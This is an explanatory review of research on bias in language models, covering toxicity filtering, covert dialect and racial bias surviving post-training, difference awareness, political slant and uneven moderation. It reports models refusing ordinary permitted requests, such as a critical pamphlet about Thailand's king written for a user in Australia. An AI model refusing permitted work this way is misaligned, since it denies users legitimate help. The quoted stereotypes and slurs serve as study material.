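A model that has rarely seen insults may be bad at recognising them. This matters for minorities because websites use language models to find and remove abuse. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. Models trained with stricter toxicity filters wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying it, even after further training on labelled examples. The test material included hostile statements about minority groups. Welbl and colleagues had found a similar but modest drop in toxicity detection when they built a classifier on their most strictly filtered model.

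Longpre and colleagues found that toxicity filters also reduced performance on ordinary questions. With a filter that kept 76% of the documents, question answering was 2.0% worse than with no filter. Having less training data may explain part of this drop, but probably not all of it, since removing the least toxic 8% of documents improved question answering by 1.7%. Removing the least toxic documents also gave the best results at recognising offensive language. Some toxic documents are also well written. In one of the corpora, books had the highest toxicity scores of any source and were among the best-written.

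Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then detoxified the models in several ways, including steering. Their steering method works in three steps:

1. Simple classifiers learn to tell toxic from non-toxic text using the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model.
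2. The researchers pick the 30 heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
3. While the model writes, they shift the activity of those heads away from the direction associated with toxicity.

The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts about minority groups. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much general ability each model kept, and lower is better.

| Detoxification | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
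|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the C4-only model before detoxification. It was less toxic after every kind of detoxification, though only slightly with example answers. With weak steering, it was less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the C4-only model with strong steering. The benefit of steering shrank once 4chan made up more than about 10% of the data.

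Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples doesn't form a clear internal concept of toxicity. Its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated things, so steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs them. If those things include mentions of identity, a clearer concept might let developers suppress hostility to gay people without suppressing the word "gay". But the study reports only overall toxicity, with no results by group or dialect, and its scores come from Perspective. Text from 4chan is also a poor substitute for the text that filters remove, because it would teach a model how people insult gay men without teaching it how gay men talk among themselves.

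### Filtering words instead of documents

Most filters delete a whole document because of a few words. Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). They tried to stop models learning medicine, which they chose as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They did not test offensive language.

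A classifier reads each token in context and marks it if it belongs to the unwanted subject. The researchers then either hide the marked tokens from the model or let it read them without training it to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did. Hiding tokens also suppressed medical ability much more than filtering documents. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to match the medical ability of the largest model trained with hidden tokens, compared with about one-thirtieth to match the largest model trained on filtered documents.

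Applied to offensive language, this approach could keep James Baldwin's interview in the corpus and mask only the slur. If the model could still read the masked word, it might learn something about its meaning without learning to write it. But a classifier that mistakes AAE for abuse would still mask AAE, though more narrowly. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well if developers set it to catch more and accept more false positives, but for minority text those false positives are the main drawback.

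The results also may not carry over to offensive language. Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse medical questions, and the models that had never seen the hidden tokens learned this better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that these models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That shortcut wouldn't work for offensive language, which usually combines familiar words in a hostile way. For example, removing a single token wouldn't fix a sentence saying that women are too emotional to manage people.

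### The goal and the means

Much of the harm from detoxification probably comes from classifier errors rather than from removing offensive text. Most of the damage that Xu and colleagues measured would probably disappear with an accurate classifier, because it would not steer a model away from harmless tweets in AAE. The same is probably true of much of the extra loss on Wikipedia sentences about women and ethnic minorities. Welbl and colleagues say the trade-off is "not necessarily unavoidable" if classifiers become less biased. But classifiers are hard to fix, and the best repair that Zhou and colleagues tried removed only about a third of the racial gap.

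Even a filter that removes only abuse might do some harm. If much of the web's text about a group is abusive, deleting it leaves less text about that group. Developers can offset this by adding text about the group. When Veloso and colleagues trained a model further on their harmless examples of queer slang, it predicted unseen examples better, and its stereotype scores also fell.

The trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found is more fundamental, because a perfect filter would remove exactly the examples from which a model learns to recognise abuse. But it applies only to removing offensive text from the training data. Developers can instead let the model learn offensive language and then train or steer it not to use that language, as Li and colleagues did. The model can still produce it, though, if the safeguards are removed. Rathi and Radford point out that people can often undo safeguards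 added after pretraining, especially when they can retrain the model themselves.

Better technology can't settle how a model should handle reclaimed slurs, because developers first have to decide whether it should use them at all. Welbl and colleagues think it shouldn't, because a language model belongs to no group and so can't speak as a member of one. They accept that this would be wrong for some applications. One example might be helping a novelist write dialogue between gay friends. Even on their view, a model should understand these words when a user writes them.

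## Whether post-training removes bias or hides it

Post-training could in principle correct both faults at once, because the people who rate a model's answers can mark down insults and stereotypes. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early test. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had 40 contractors write example answers and rank answers from the model. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the examples and, through a reward model, on the rankings.

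"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. But InstructGPT was not significantly better on two bias tests, CrowS-Pairs and Winogender. Winogender checks whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by gender.

Toxicity may have dropped partly because the prompt asked for respect and the training taught the model to follow instructions. The bias result is also limited, because CrowS-Pairs uses ready-made sentences and can miss a change in what the model tells its users.

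Later researchers distinguish overt bias, which appears when someone asks a model directly about a group, from covert bias, which appears only in indirect tasks. If post-training reduces only overt bias, a developer who tests with direct questions will see an improvement even though the model still treats groups unequally in indirect tasks.

### Judging writers by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their version for language models works like this:

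1. They take a tweet in AAE and a translation into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They had 2,019 such pairs, along with unpaired tweets in both varieties.
2. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be".
3. They compare how probable the model makes words such as "intelligent" or "lazy" after each version.

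The prompts never mention race, and the paired texts have the same meaning, so a consistent difference in the models' responses to them must come from the dialect. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The researchers took their trait adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English (AAE) included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive traits, such as "brilliant", but these models' strongest associations with AAE were all negative.

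Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the people in the older studies answered a direct question about a named group, while the models judged the writers of tweets. People who judged the same tweets might also have been harsh.

The researchers then had the models match the writers to jobs. The jobs least associated with AAE, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly require a degree. The jobs most associated with it included cook, soldier, guard and several in music and entertainment. How strongly the models associated a job with AAE explained about 19% of the variation in job prestige.

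In two imaginary trials, the only evidence was a text by the defendant. In the first, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In the second, the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, and the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and on texts with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results.

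To test the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated how favourable each model's strongest stereotypes were on a scale from −2 to 2. The overt stereotypes became much more favourable, rising from 0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the difference was not statistically significant.

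According to the paper's abstract, human-feedback training widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. That is accurate, but the gap grew because overt stereotypes improved, not because covert ones got worse. Each comparison used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a moderate change in either direction. GPT-3.5 may also differ from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback.

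Increasing model size had a similar effect. Larger models had lower perplexity on AAE and less overt prejudice against African Americans, but more covert prejudice against people who write in AAE. A developer could therefore repair the damage that detoxification does to a model's ability to process AAE without removing the model's covert prejudice against people who use it.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter and train against the web's open racism because they know about it, but overlook its mocking imitations of African American English (AAE). Common post-training datasets include no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and Standard American English equally.

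### When "black" is a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made a cleaner comparison, because Meta released versions of Llama 3 from before and after post-training. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and unpleasantness. In the direct prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed, for example, that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the indirect prompts, they gave it the same words and asked it to pair them up.

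| Llama 3 70B | Before post-training | After post-training | Score for an unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt bias: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Covert bias: pairs "black" with the bad word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the overt bias but made the covert bias much more consistent. Sun and colleagues think this happened because "black" and "white" are ambiguous. In their account, the post-trained model processes the two words as colours in a word-pairing task, so they don't trigger the safeguards it learned for race.

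The results of two variations on the task fit this account. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the post-trained model's score was 93.6%, almost the same as before. When the researchers replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%. That is below 50%, so the model paired the bad word with white people's names more often than with Black people's.

The researchers looked for the same pattern inside the smaller Llama 3 8B:

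1. They ran the model on a word-pairing prompt and saved its internal activity at "black" or "white".
2. They gave the model a question asking whether a blanked-out word referred to race or colour, and inserted the saved activity at the blank.
3. They recorded how far this moved the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over the model's layers.

Their score for race blindness is:

race blindness = change in P(colour) − change in P(race)

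The post-trained model's score was 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt named the words as colours (0.189). For racially distinctive names, the score was −0.345. The model without post-training scored −0.022, so it treated the two meanings about equally.

Next, they saved the activity that the phrase "Race: black and white" produced and inserted it into the pairing prompts. Covert bias in the post-trained 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between "black" and weapons fell most, from 90% to 57.5%. The insertion worked best in the model's early layers and did little after layer 18. This is good evidence that how the model interprets the word affects its answer, although 71.2% is still well above neutral.

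Fine-tuning worked better. After training on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" referred to race, covert bias fell to 42.4%. Overt bias fell too, from 61.1% to 11.5% when the researchers changed only the early layers. But some of the example answers also described racial disparities at work, so the model may have learned more than what the words mean.

The 61.1% figure is a problem for the explanation because the 8B model often agreed with stereotypes when asked directly before the extra training, so it had only weak safeguards that could fail to activate. Sun and colleagues could reply that the model hardly interpreted the words as racial in the direct prompts either, where its race-blindness score was about zero. They did not observe a safeguard activating or deactivating, so that part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

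Their result with names also makes the 91.4% less alarming. English has phrases like "black mood" and "black mark", so a model that pairs the colour black with bad things may be repeating an old metaphor. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it is less informative about a model that screens job applications. Such a model would see names far more often than the bare word "black", and the model in this test did not show bias against Black people's names.

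The account may be more relevant to dialect, because a tweet in AAE contains no word for race and so might not trigger a model's safeguards either. Sun and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments cover one family of models and one pair of words.

### Training on harmlessness alone

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models for stereotypes about age, disability, race and gender. In the indirect task, a model picks two names or words from a shuffled list of ten, five for each group, to complete a template such as "___ relates to good as ___ relates to bad". In the direct task, it rates how much it agrees with a sentence that states the stereotype.

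All six models had their highest indirect scores on gender and occupation. GPT-4o matched men and women to stereotypical jobs in 97% of the indirect trials but agreed with the stereotype in only 26% of the direct ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 95% and 55%. However, the researchers used US statistics to choose jobs held mostly by men or mostly by women, so a model that guesses a nurse is a woman will usually be right. The guess becomes unfair when the model uses it to judge a particular applicant.

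The results for race are much weaker than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. Indirect scores ranged from 27% to 46%, depending on the model. A model that filled the blanks at random would produce the stereotyped pairing this often:

5/10 × 5/9 = 28%

If a model always picked one name from each group but otherwise chose at random, the figure would be 50%. The race scores lie within or just below this range, so they don't establish a covert racial bias in any of the six models.

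Zhao and colleagues also post-trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters themselves. They used data from Anthropic's early work, in which crowd workers picked the more harmful of two answers, and trained the models to favour the other one. They measured bias every 100 steps. Overt bias fell to nearly zero, while covert bias stayed within a fixed range. The crowd workers had no separate label for bias, so the experiment tests fairly directly what a model learns from a single label for harm.

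| Study | Models compared | Overt bias | Covert bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Much lower | No significant change |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3 70B before and after post-training | Much lower | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B during post-training | Falls to nearly zero | Roughly stable |

All three comparisons found that post-training reduces overt bias, and none found that it reduces covert bias. Only one found an increase in covert bias, on a task where the key words have an innocent meaning. "Hides" is therefore slightly misleading. For the most part, post-training corrected overt bias and left covert bias unchanged, and people are misled only if they take the change in overt bias as evidence about covert bias.

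### Refusing insults but not compliments

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven recent models on seven kinds of task. The tasks range from direct decisions to filling in blanks and cover nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and nationality.

Their clearest finding is that models refused negative descriptions more often than positive ones. In the fill-in-the-blank task, where a model chooses which group fits a description, models refused 13.6% of negative descriptions and 3.4% of positive ones in prompts about race. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. Models sometimes declined to choose who was "polluted", a demeaning word for castes treated as untouchable, but almost never declined to choose who was "pure".

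Post-training would produce this pattern if it taught models to avoid offensive language more than social bias. Calling Brahmins pure offends few people, but it supports the same hierarchy as the insult of calling a low caste polluted. Still, models refused even the negative prompts about race only about one time in seven. For accents, the difference between negative and positive prompts was negligible.

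Kumar and colleagues' main claim is that models counter stereotypes when asked directly and reproduce them in indirect tasks. This is harder to accept, because in the most direct task, models that answered chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time. The table shows how often each model's answers were stereotyped, averaged over two direct tasks and four indirect ones.

| Model | Direct decisions | Direct tasks, average | Indirect tasks, average |
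|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 84.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 99.8% | 73.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok-4.1, non-reasoning | 99.7% | 90.8% | 78.5% |
| Grok-4.1, reasoning | 100% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 100% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 64.3% | 71.7% |

Four of the seven models gave more stereotyped answers in the direct tasks. The paper's main example, GPT-5.4-mini, also contradicts the claim, since it chose the stereotype in every direct decision but in only 57.4% of sentence completions.

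Kumar and colleagues offer a narrower account that fits better. They argue that post-training works through refusal, so a model either declines a direct question or answers it with the stereotype. But models refused only 16.1% of the direct decisions on average, so refusal would hide little of the bias. The 98% figure also rests on few answers for some models. The researchers list 2,478 decision prompts but scored only 136 answers from GPT-OSS-120B and 256 from Kimi-K2. Refusals can't account for all the missing answers, since Grok-4.1 refused at most 5.6% of prompts in any task but has only about 400 scored decisions per version.

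Some models did appear to counter stereotypes on the other direct task, in which the model chooses the more plausible of two sentences, for instance that a person from one caste or another "was asked not to touch anyone and to sit on the floor". Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the stereotyped sentence only 15.6% of the time. But that sentence always came first, so a model that tended to pick the second sentence would look unprejudiced. And someone who knows how caste discrimination works would pick the sentence about the lower caste without approving of the discrimination.

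Kumar and colleagues also found more stereotyping where fewer benchmarks exist, and suspect that developers work on the biases that tests measure. Caste, with one benchmark, scored 0.727, while race, with seven, scored 0.606. The pattern is inconsistent, though, since gender, with eight benchmarks, scored almost the same as nationality, with one (0.654 and 0.650). The researchers didn't test any model before its post-training, so their results can't show what post-training changed.

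### Whether indirect tests predict decisions

Covert bias matters most if it affects how a model treats people, and several features of these tests make that hard to judge. One is that Sun and colleagues' pairing task forces the model to attach the bad word to somebody. They also had the model always give its most probable answer, as Zhao and colleagues did. If a model gives "black" a probability of 52% and "white" 48% in every prompt about a revolver, it will answer "black" every time and score 100%, though its preference is tiny. A rise from 64.1% to 91.4% therefore means that the model leans the same way in more prompts, but it may still lean only slightly.

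Some prompts also ask for the stereotype. In one of Kumar and colleagues' indirect tasks, the model writes two short profiles and assigns the people to a higher and a lower role "based on common societal perceptions". A model that gives the disadvantaged person the lower role is following the instruction. GPT-5.4-mini made that assignment only 7% of the time, which suggests that post-training can push a model beyond neutral, to reversing the stereotype, in indirect tasks too. Their fill-in-the-blank prompts ask for the "most contextually logical" group, and every model chose the expected one about 99% of the time. This measures the models' ability to recognize prejudice at least as much as any prejudice of their own.

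Hofmann and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they compare a model's probabilities after two texts, and their prompts never mention a group. But their trials are artificial, since real courts don't convict people based on a tweet about a bad dream, and they acknowledge that they constructed the details of the tasks. A model given a full case file might put much less weight on the defendant's dialect, or dialect might still decide close cases. If the difference of 6.6 percentage points in convictions carried over to real cases, it would be a grave injustice, so the possibility is worth testing even if it turns out to be small.

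Direct tests of decisions are more reassuring. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) ran ten models on established benchmarks. In one of these, DiscrimEval, the model decides whether a person should get something such as a job or a loan, and only the person's age, gender or race changes between questions. GPT-4o scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on DiscrimEval and BBQ, where 1 is perfectly fair. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o matched men and women to stereotypical jobs 97% of the time. A model can evidently make strong stereotypical associations in a word task and still give nearly equal answers about who should be hired.

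But DiscrimEval is a direct test, because it varies a person's stated group, and post-training may have taught GPT-4o to be careful with exactly this kind of question. OpenAI's own test with typically male and female names is closer to ordinary use. A fairer test for dialect would give a model complete job applications that differ only in whether the cover letter contains features of African American English, and compare which applicants it shortlists.

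### Treating everyone alike

Many bias tests reward a model for giving the same answer about every group, so post-training could also produce good scores by teaching models to ignore group differences. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them favour identical treatment. Yet the right answer sometimes depends on the group. The US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may limit its search for a director to Jews. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude about military fitness requirements, it answered that they were the same for both sexes.

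They call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. To measure it, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer singles out one group. In the other half, it treats both groups the same. They calculate two scores:

difference awareness = correct answers that single out a group / all questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct answers that single out a group / (those answers + answers that single out a group when none should be)

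Suppose a model singles out the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for singling one out, and wrongly singles one out in 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 0.6. Its contextual awareness is 0.75, because it was right in 600 of the 800 cases where it singled out a group. A model that treated all groups alike would have a difference awareness of zero.

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, the two fairest models on the established benchmarks, seldom scored above 0.75 on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Telling models to notice differences made them single out groups when they shouldn't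 have.

Four of the eight sets have factual answers, on subjects such as employment law and the religious make-up of countries. The answers to the other four depend on values. In one, the model must say whether there should be extra efforts to recruit Black Americans or white Americans into an occupation, and "no" counts as wrong if Black Americans are underrepresented in it. Many opponents of affirmative action would answer "no" on principle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may reject the values in these sets, and they advise against averaging the eight scores. They also caution that multiple-choice results may not predict how a model behaves in real use. All ten models had already been through post-training, so the study can't show that post-training caused the low scores.

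Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models are capable of difference awareness but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had each model first decide whether group membership matters in the situation, then answer the question. Across ten models and the four question sets that depend on values, this method produced higher difference awareness than four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations.

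They also looked for the easier rule inside seven of the models. They gave each model the same question with opposite labels and found some neurons that respond to "treat alike" and others that respond to "recognise a difference". Switching off either kind made the matching answers much worse than switching off random neurons did. The equal-treatment neurons were fewer and more closely coordinated, and in six of the seven models they were the more active kind in over 70% of ordinary questions. This fits the idea that equal treatment is the default, though some of these neurons may respond to the wording of the labels rather than a principle of fairness.

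The two-step method has a drawback that varies by subject. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column is derived from the accuracy figures Zhang and colleagues report.

| Subject | Right when one group should be singled out | Right when groups should be treated alike |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped assumptions | 17% → 42% | 97% → 96% |
| Offensive statements | 27% → 44% | 92% → 94% |
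| Affirmative action | 77% → 90% | 44% → 14% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 56% | 96% → 65% |

On stereotypes and offensive statements, the model became better at identifying when harm depends on the target, with almost no downside. These gains support the claim that it had some unused ability. On affirmative action, its first step classified group membership as relevant in 96.7% of questions, when the correct share was half, so it had largely exchanged one blanket rule for another. Its overall accuracy on affirmative action was 85.9% when the researchers supplied the correct first step, compared with 51.9% when it generated that step itself. The model mostly identified the right group to help once it was told that group membership should count, but people also disagree about whether it should count.

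## Whether words and framings can be chosen neutrally

Suppose a user asks a model about people who live in the United States without legal permission. Most of the familiar terms for them are associated with one side of a political argument. "Illegal aliens" emphasizes the breach of law, while "undocumented immigrants" makes the problem sound like missing paperwork. A developer could give the model one of at least four rules for choosing a term.

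The simplest rule is to copy the user's word. The model then doesn't correct anyone's language, so a user who writes "illegals" doesn't get a lecture. But the developer lets each user choose the framing, so if two neighbours ask the same question with different labels, one will read about lawbreakers and the other about immigrants without papers. The rule doesn't help when the user hasn't used a label or wants a leaflet for both neighbours, and it would have the model repeat slurs.

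A developer who uses the statutory term leaves the choice of word to lawmakers. US immigration law uses "alien" for anyone who isn't a citizen or national, so the model could at least cite a source for the word. But the legal term varies by place, and European Union law on deportation uses "illegally staying third-country nationals". A precise legal term can also sound hostile in conversation, where "alien" usually means an outsider or a visitor from space. People who want the law changed would also have to discuss it in that law's vocabulary.

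It is ordinary courtesy to call a nationality or religion by the name its members prefer. In the immigration debate, following this rule means siding with immigrants' advocates, who mostly say "undocumented". Supporters of stricter enforcement object that many of the immigrants described this way have documents, such as expired visas, but lack permission to stay. Members of a group may also disagree about words for themselves, as Chance and colleagues' raters did about slurs. Hardly anyone would use every group's preferred name, since some white supremacists call themselves "race realists".

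Finally, the model could describe people instead of labelling them, for example as "people living in the country without legal permission". The Associated Press has told its journalists to do roughly this since 2013, when it restricted "illegal" to actions rather than people. This is probably the least loaded of the four options, because it states the breach of law and still calls them people. But it treats legal status as the main fact about them, and someone who considers "illegal immigrant" plain English may see the longer phrase as a euphemism. The phrase is also awkward to repeat, and replacing it with a shorter term brings back the problem of choosing a label.

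A question can be slanted without using a loaded label. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five versions of each question, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". One "conservative neutral" question asks about the biggest costs of "an open US border with Mexico", which assumes that the border is open. Its "liberal neutral" counterpart asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the south, but many conservatives would reply that they oppose illegal entry, not immigrants. A model that answers either question as written accepts its premise, but correcting the premise may seem like arguing with the user.

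### Slant in opinions

Early evidence that chatbots lean politically came from questionnaires. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief for the conservative Manhattan Institute, reports that 14 of 15 political orientation tests classified the answers of the January 2023 version of ChatGPT as left-leaning, and one classified them as moderate. The lean was easy to change, whatever its cause. After Rozado fine-tuned a related OpenAI model on a few hundred right-leaning answers, for less than $300 in computing costs, the model scored as right-leaning on other tests.

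Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, though, so these tests may not show what users see. AI as Normal Technology's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticises another early study for putting all its questions into one prompt. After a while the model seemed to stop following its instructions and answer every question the same way.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had Americans rate the political slant of language models' answers. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. The raters compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives the total as 180,126 evaluations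 from 10,007 people.

Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people, especially Republicans, perceived less slant.

This design measures perception, and an accurate answer can look slanted if the facts favor one party. That is less of a problem for questions about values, and it doesn't easily explain why Gemini seemed more neutral than competing models on the same questions.

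Schaul (2026) reused the researchers' questions in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, published in The Washington Post eleven months after President Trump's order against "woke AI". Schaul had each model answer in at most 30 words and recorded whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the test covered six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

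GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college and raising taxes on the wealthy. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers, including on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, a question on which no other model argued for conquest.

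OpenAI told the Post that it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit is a weakness, because a model limited to 30 words may omit the other side's case even if it would include that case in a longer answer. But Gemini fit both sides within the same limit. Schaul was the only person who classified the answers, although an automated check agreed in 98% of cases and repeated runs gave fairly stable results.

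A model's left-leaning answers do not necessarily predict how it will classify other people's writing. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. Models whose idea of the centre lay to the left would be expected to label such articles as right-leaning instead. The models were also poor at identifying content from either extreme, correctly labelling 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content.

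### Asymmetry in what gets blocked

A company's chatbot could answer political questions evenly while its filters protected some groups more than others. Rozado tested this separately in January 2023, using the hate category of OpenAI's moderation system, a classifier that other software can use to block or filter text. The procedure was simple:

1. Rozado combined 356 adjectives for bad traits with 19 sentence templates.
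2. He inserted the names of different groups, so that each group received the same insults.
3. He compared how often the classifier flagged the insults as hateful.

The classifier flagged insults about women more often than the same insults about men, about liberals more often than about conservatives, and about Democrats more often than about Republicans. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, insults about disabled, gay, transgender, Asian, Black and Muslim people were the most likely to be flagged, much more so than those about Christians and Mormons. Rozado thought the pattern resembled left-leaning ideas about which groups are vulnerable. The match was imperfect, since the classifier gave little protection to old people, poor people or those with little education.

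The test can't show whether anyone intended this. OpenAI had already tried to correct a similar fault. Its paper on the classifier, quoted in UnHerd (2022), describes training it on templates such as "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded", with either a group or a random object as the subject. Rozado's results suggest that the correction was incomplete. The cause could be abuse of certain groups in the training data, which Xu and colleagues blamed for similar errors. That explanation fits the gap between Democrats and Republicans less naturally, and raters' own politics might matter more there.

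Later researchers have found unequal standards in other systems. PsyPost's *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* describes a study in which several language models had different thresholds for calling a statement hateful, depending on the group it mentioned. A model might label almost any negative remark about one group hateful but require much more aggressive language for another. This supports Rozado's general finding, but not necessarily the same ranking of groups.

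Filtering insults against a group more strictly doesn't necessarily favour that group. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) reports tests of five moderation services on text about nine identity groups. The services wrongly flagged text about identity more often than other text, and the errors followed stereotypes. The services tended to flag text about disability as being about self-harm or health, and text about non-Christians as violent or hateful.

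Both results could come from the same fault. Imagine a classifier that flags any text scoring above 0.5 and adds 0.2 to the score whenever the text mentions Muslims. An insult that scores 0.4 when aimed at Christians passes, but the same insult aimed at Muslims scores 0.6 and is flagged. The classifier also flags a harmless post about a Muslim funeral, which scores 0.55 instead of the 0.35 it would score if the funeral were Christian. A conservative could correctly cite the first case as favouritism towards Muslims, and a Muslim could correctly cite the second as censorship.

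ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the most recent test of unequal blocking, which doesn't follow the American left-right divide. Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, ran the study. Acting as a user in Australia, the board asked ten commercial models seven kinds of question in English, including requests for critical pamphlets and limericks.

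The models were much more likely to criticise authorities in places such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States than in China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand, where the law restricts such criticism. Claude, for example, wrote pamphlets against Trump and King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king. An Australian in Brisbane is free to criticise all three, so the models were in effect applying Thai limits to a user outside Thailand. The board couldn't determine the cause but suggested biases in the training data or companies' caution about legal risk.

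The same Associated Press report covers a study of opinions rather than refusals. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said China is generally not considered one, but in Chinese it said the answer depends on the definition of democracy. Testing a model only in English can therefore miss a slant that users of other languages see.

### What developers promise and measure

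OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to be politically neutral by default, but they measure different things. OpenAI's test covers 100 topics, and another model scores the answers on five kinds of bias. Two of these concern the user's wording. "User invalidation" means dismissing the user's view, for example by "placing user phrasing in scare quotes". "User escalation" means using language that "mirrors and amplifies the political stance" in the question. The other three are presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to answer without good reason.

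Under this scheme, a model would lose points for putting the user's "illegals" in quotation marks, and might also lose points for adopting the word enthusiastically. Anthropic says more directly that Claude should "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible". Both companies' standards seem to favour describing people without a label, though neither settles which terms are neutral.

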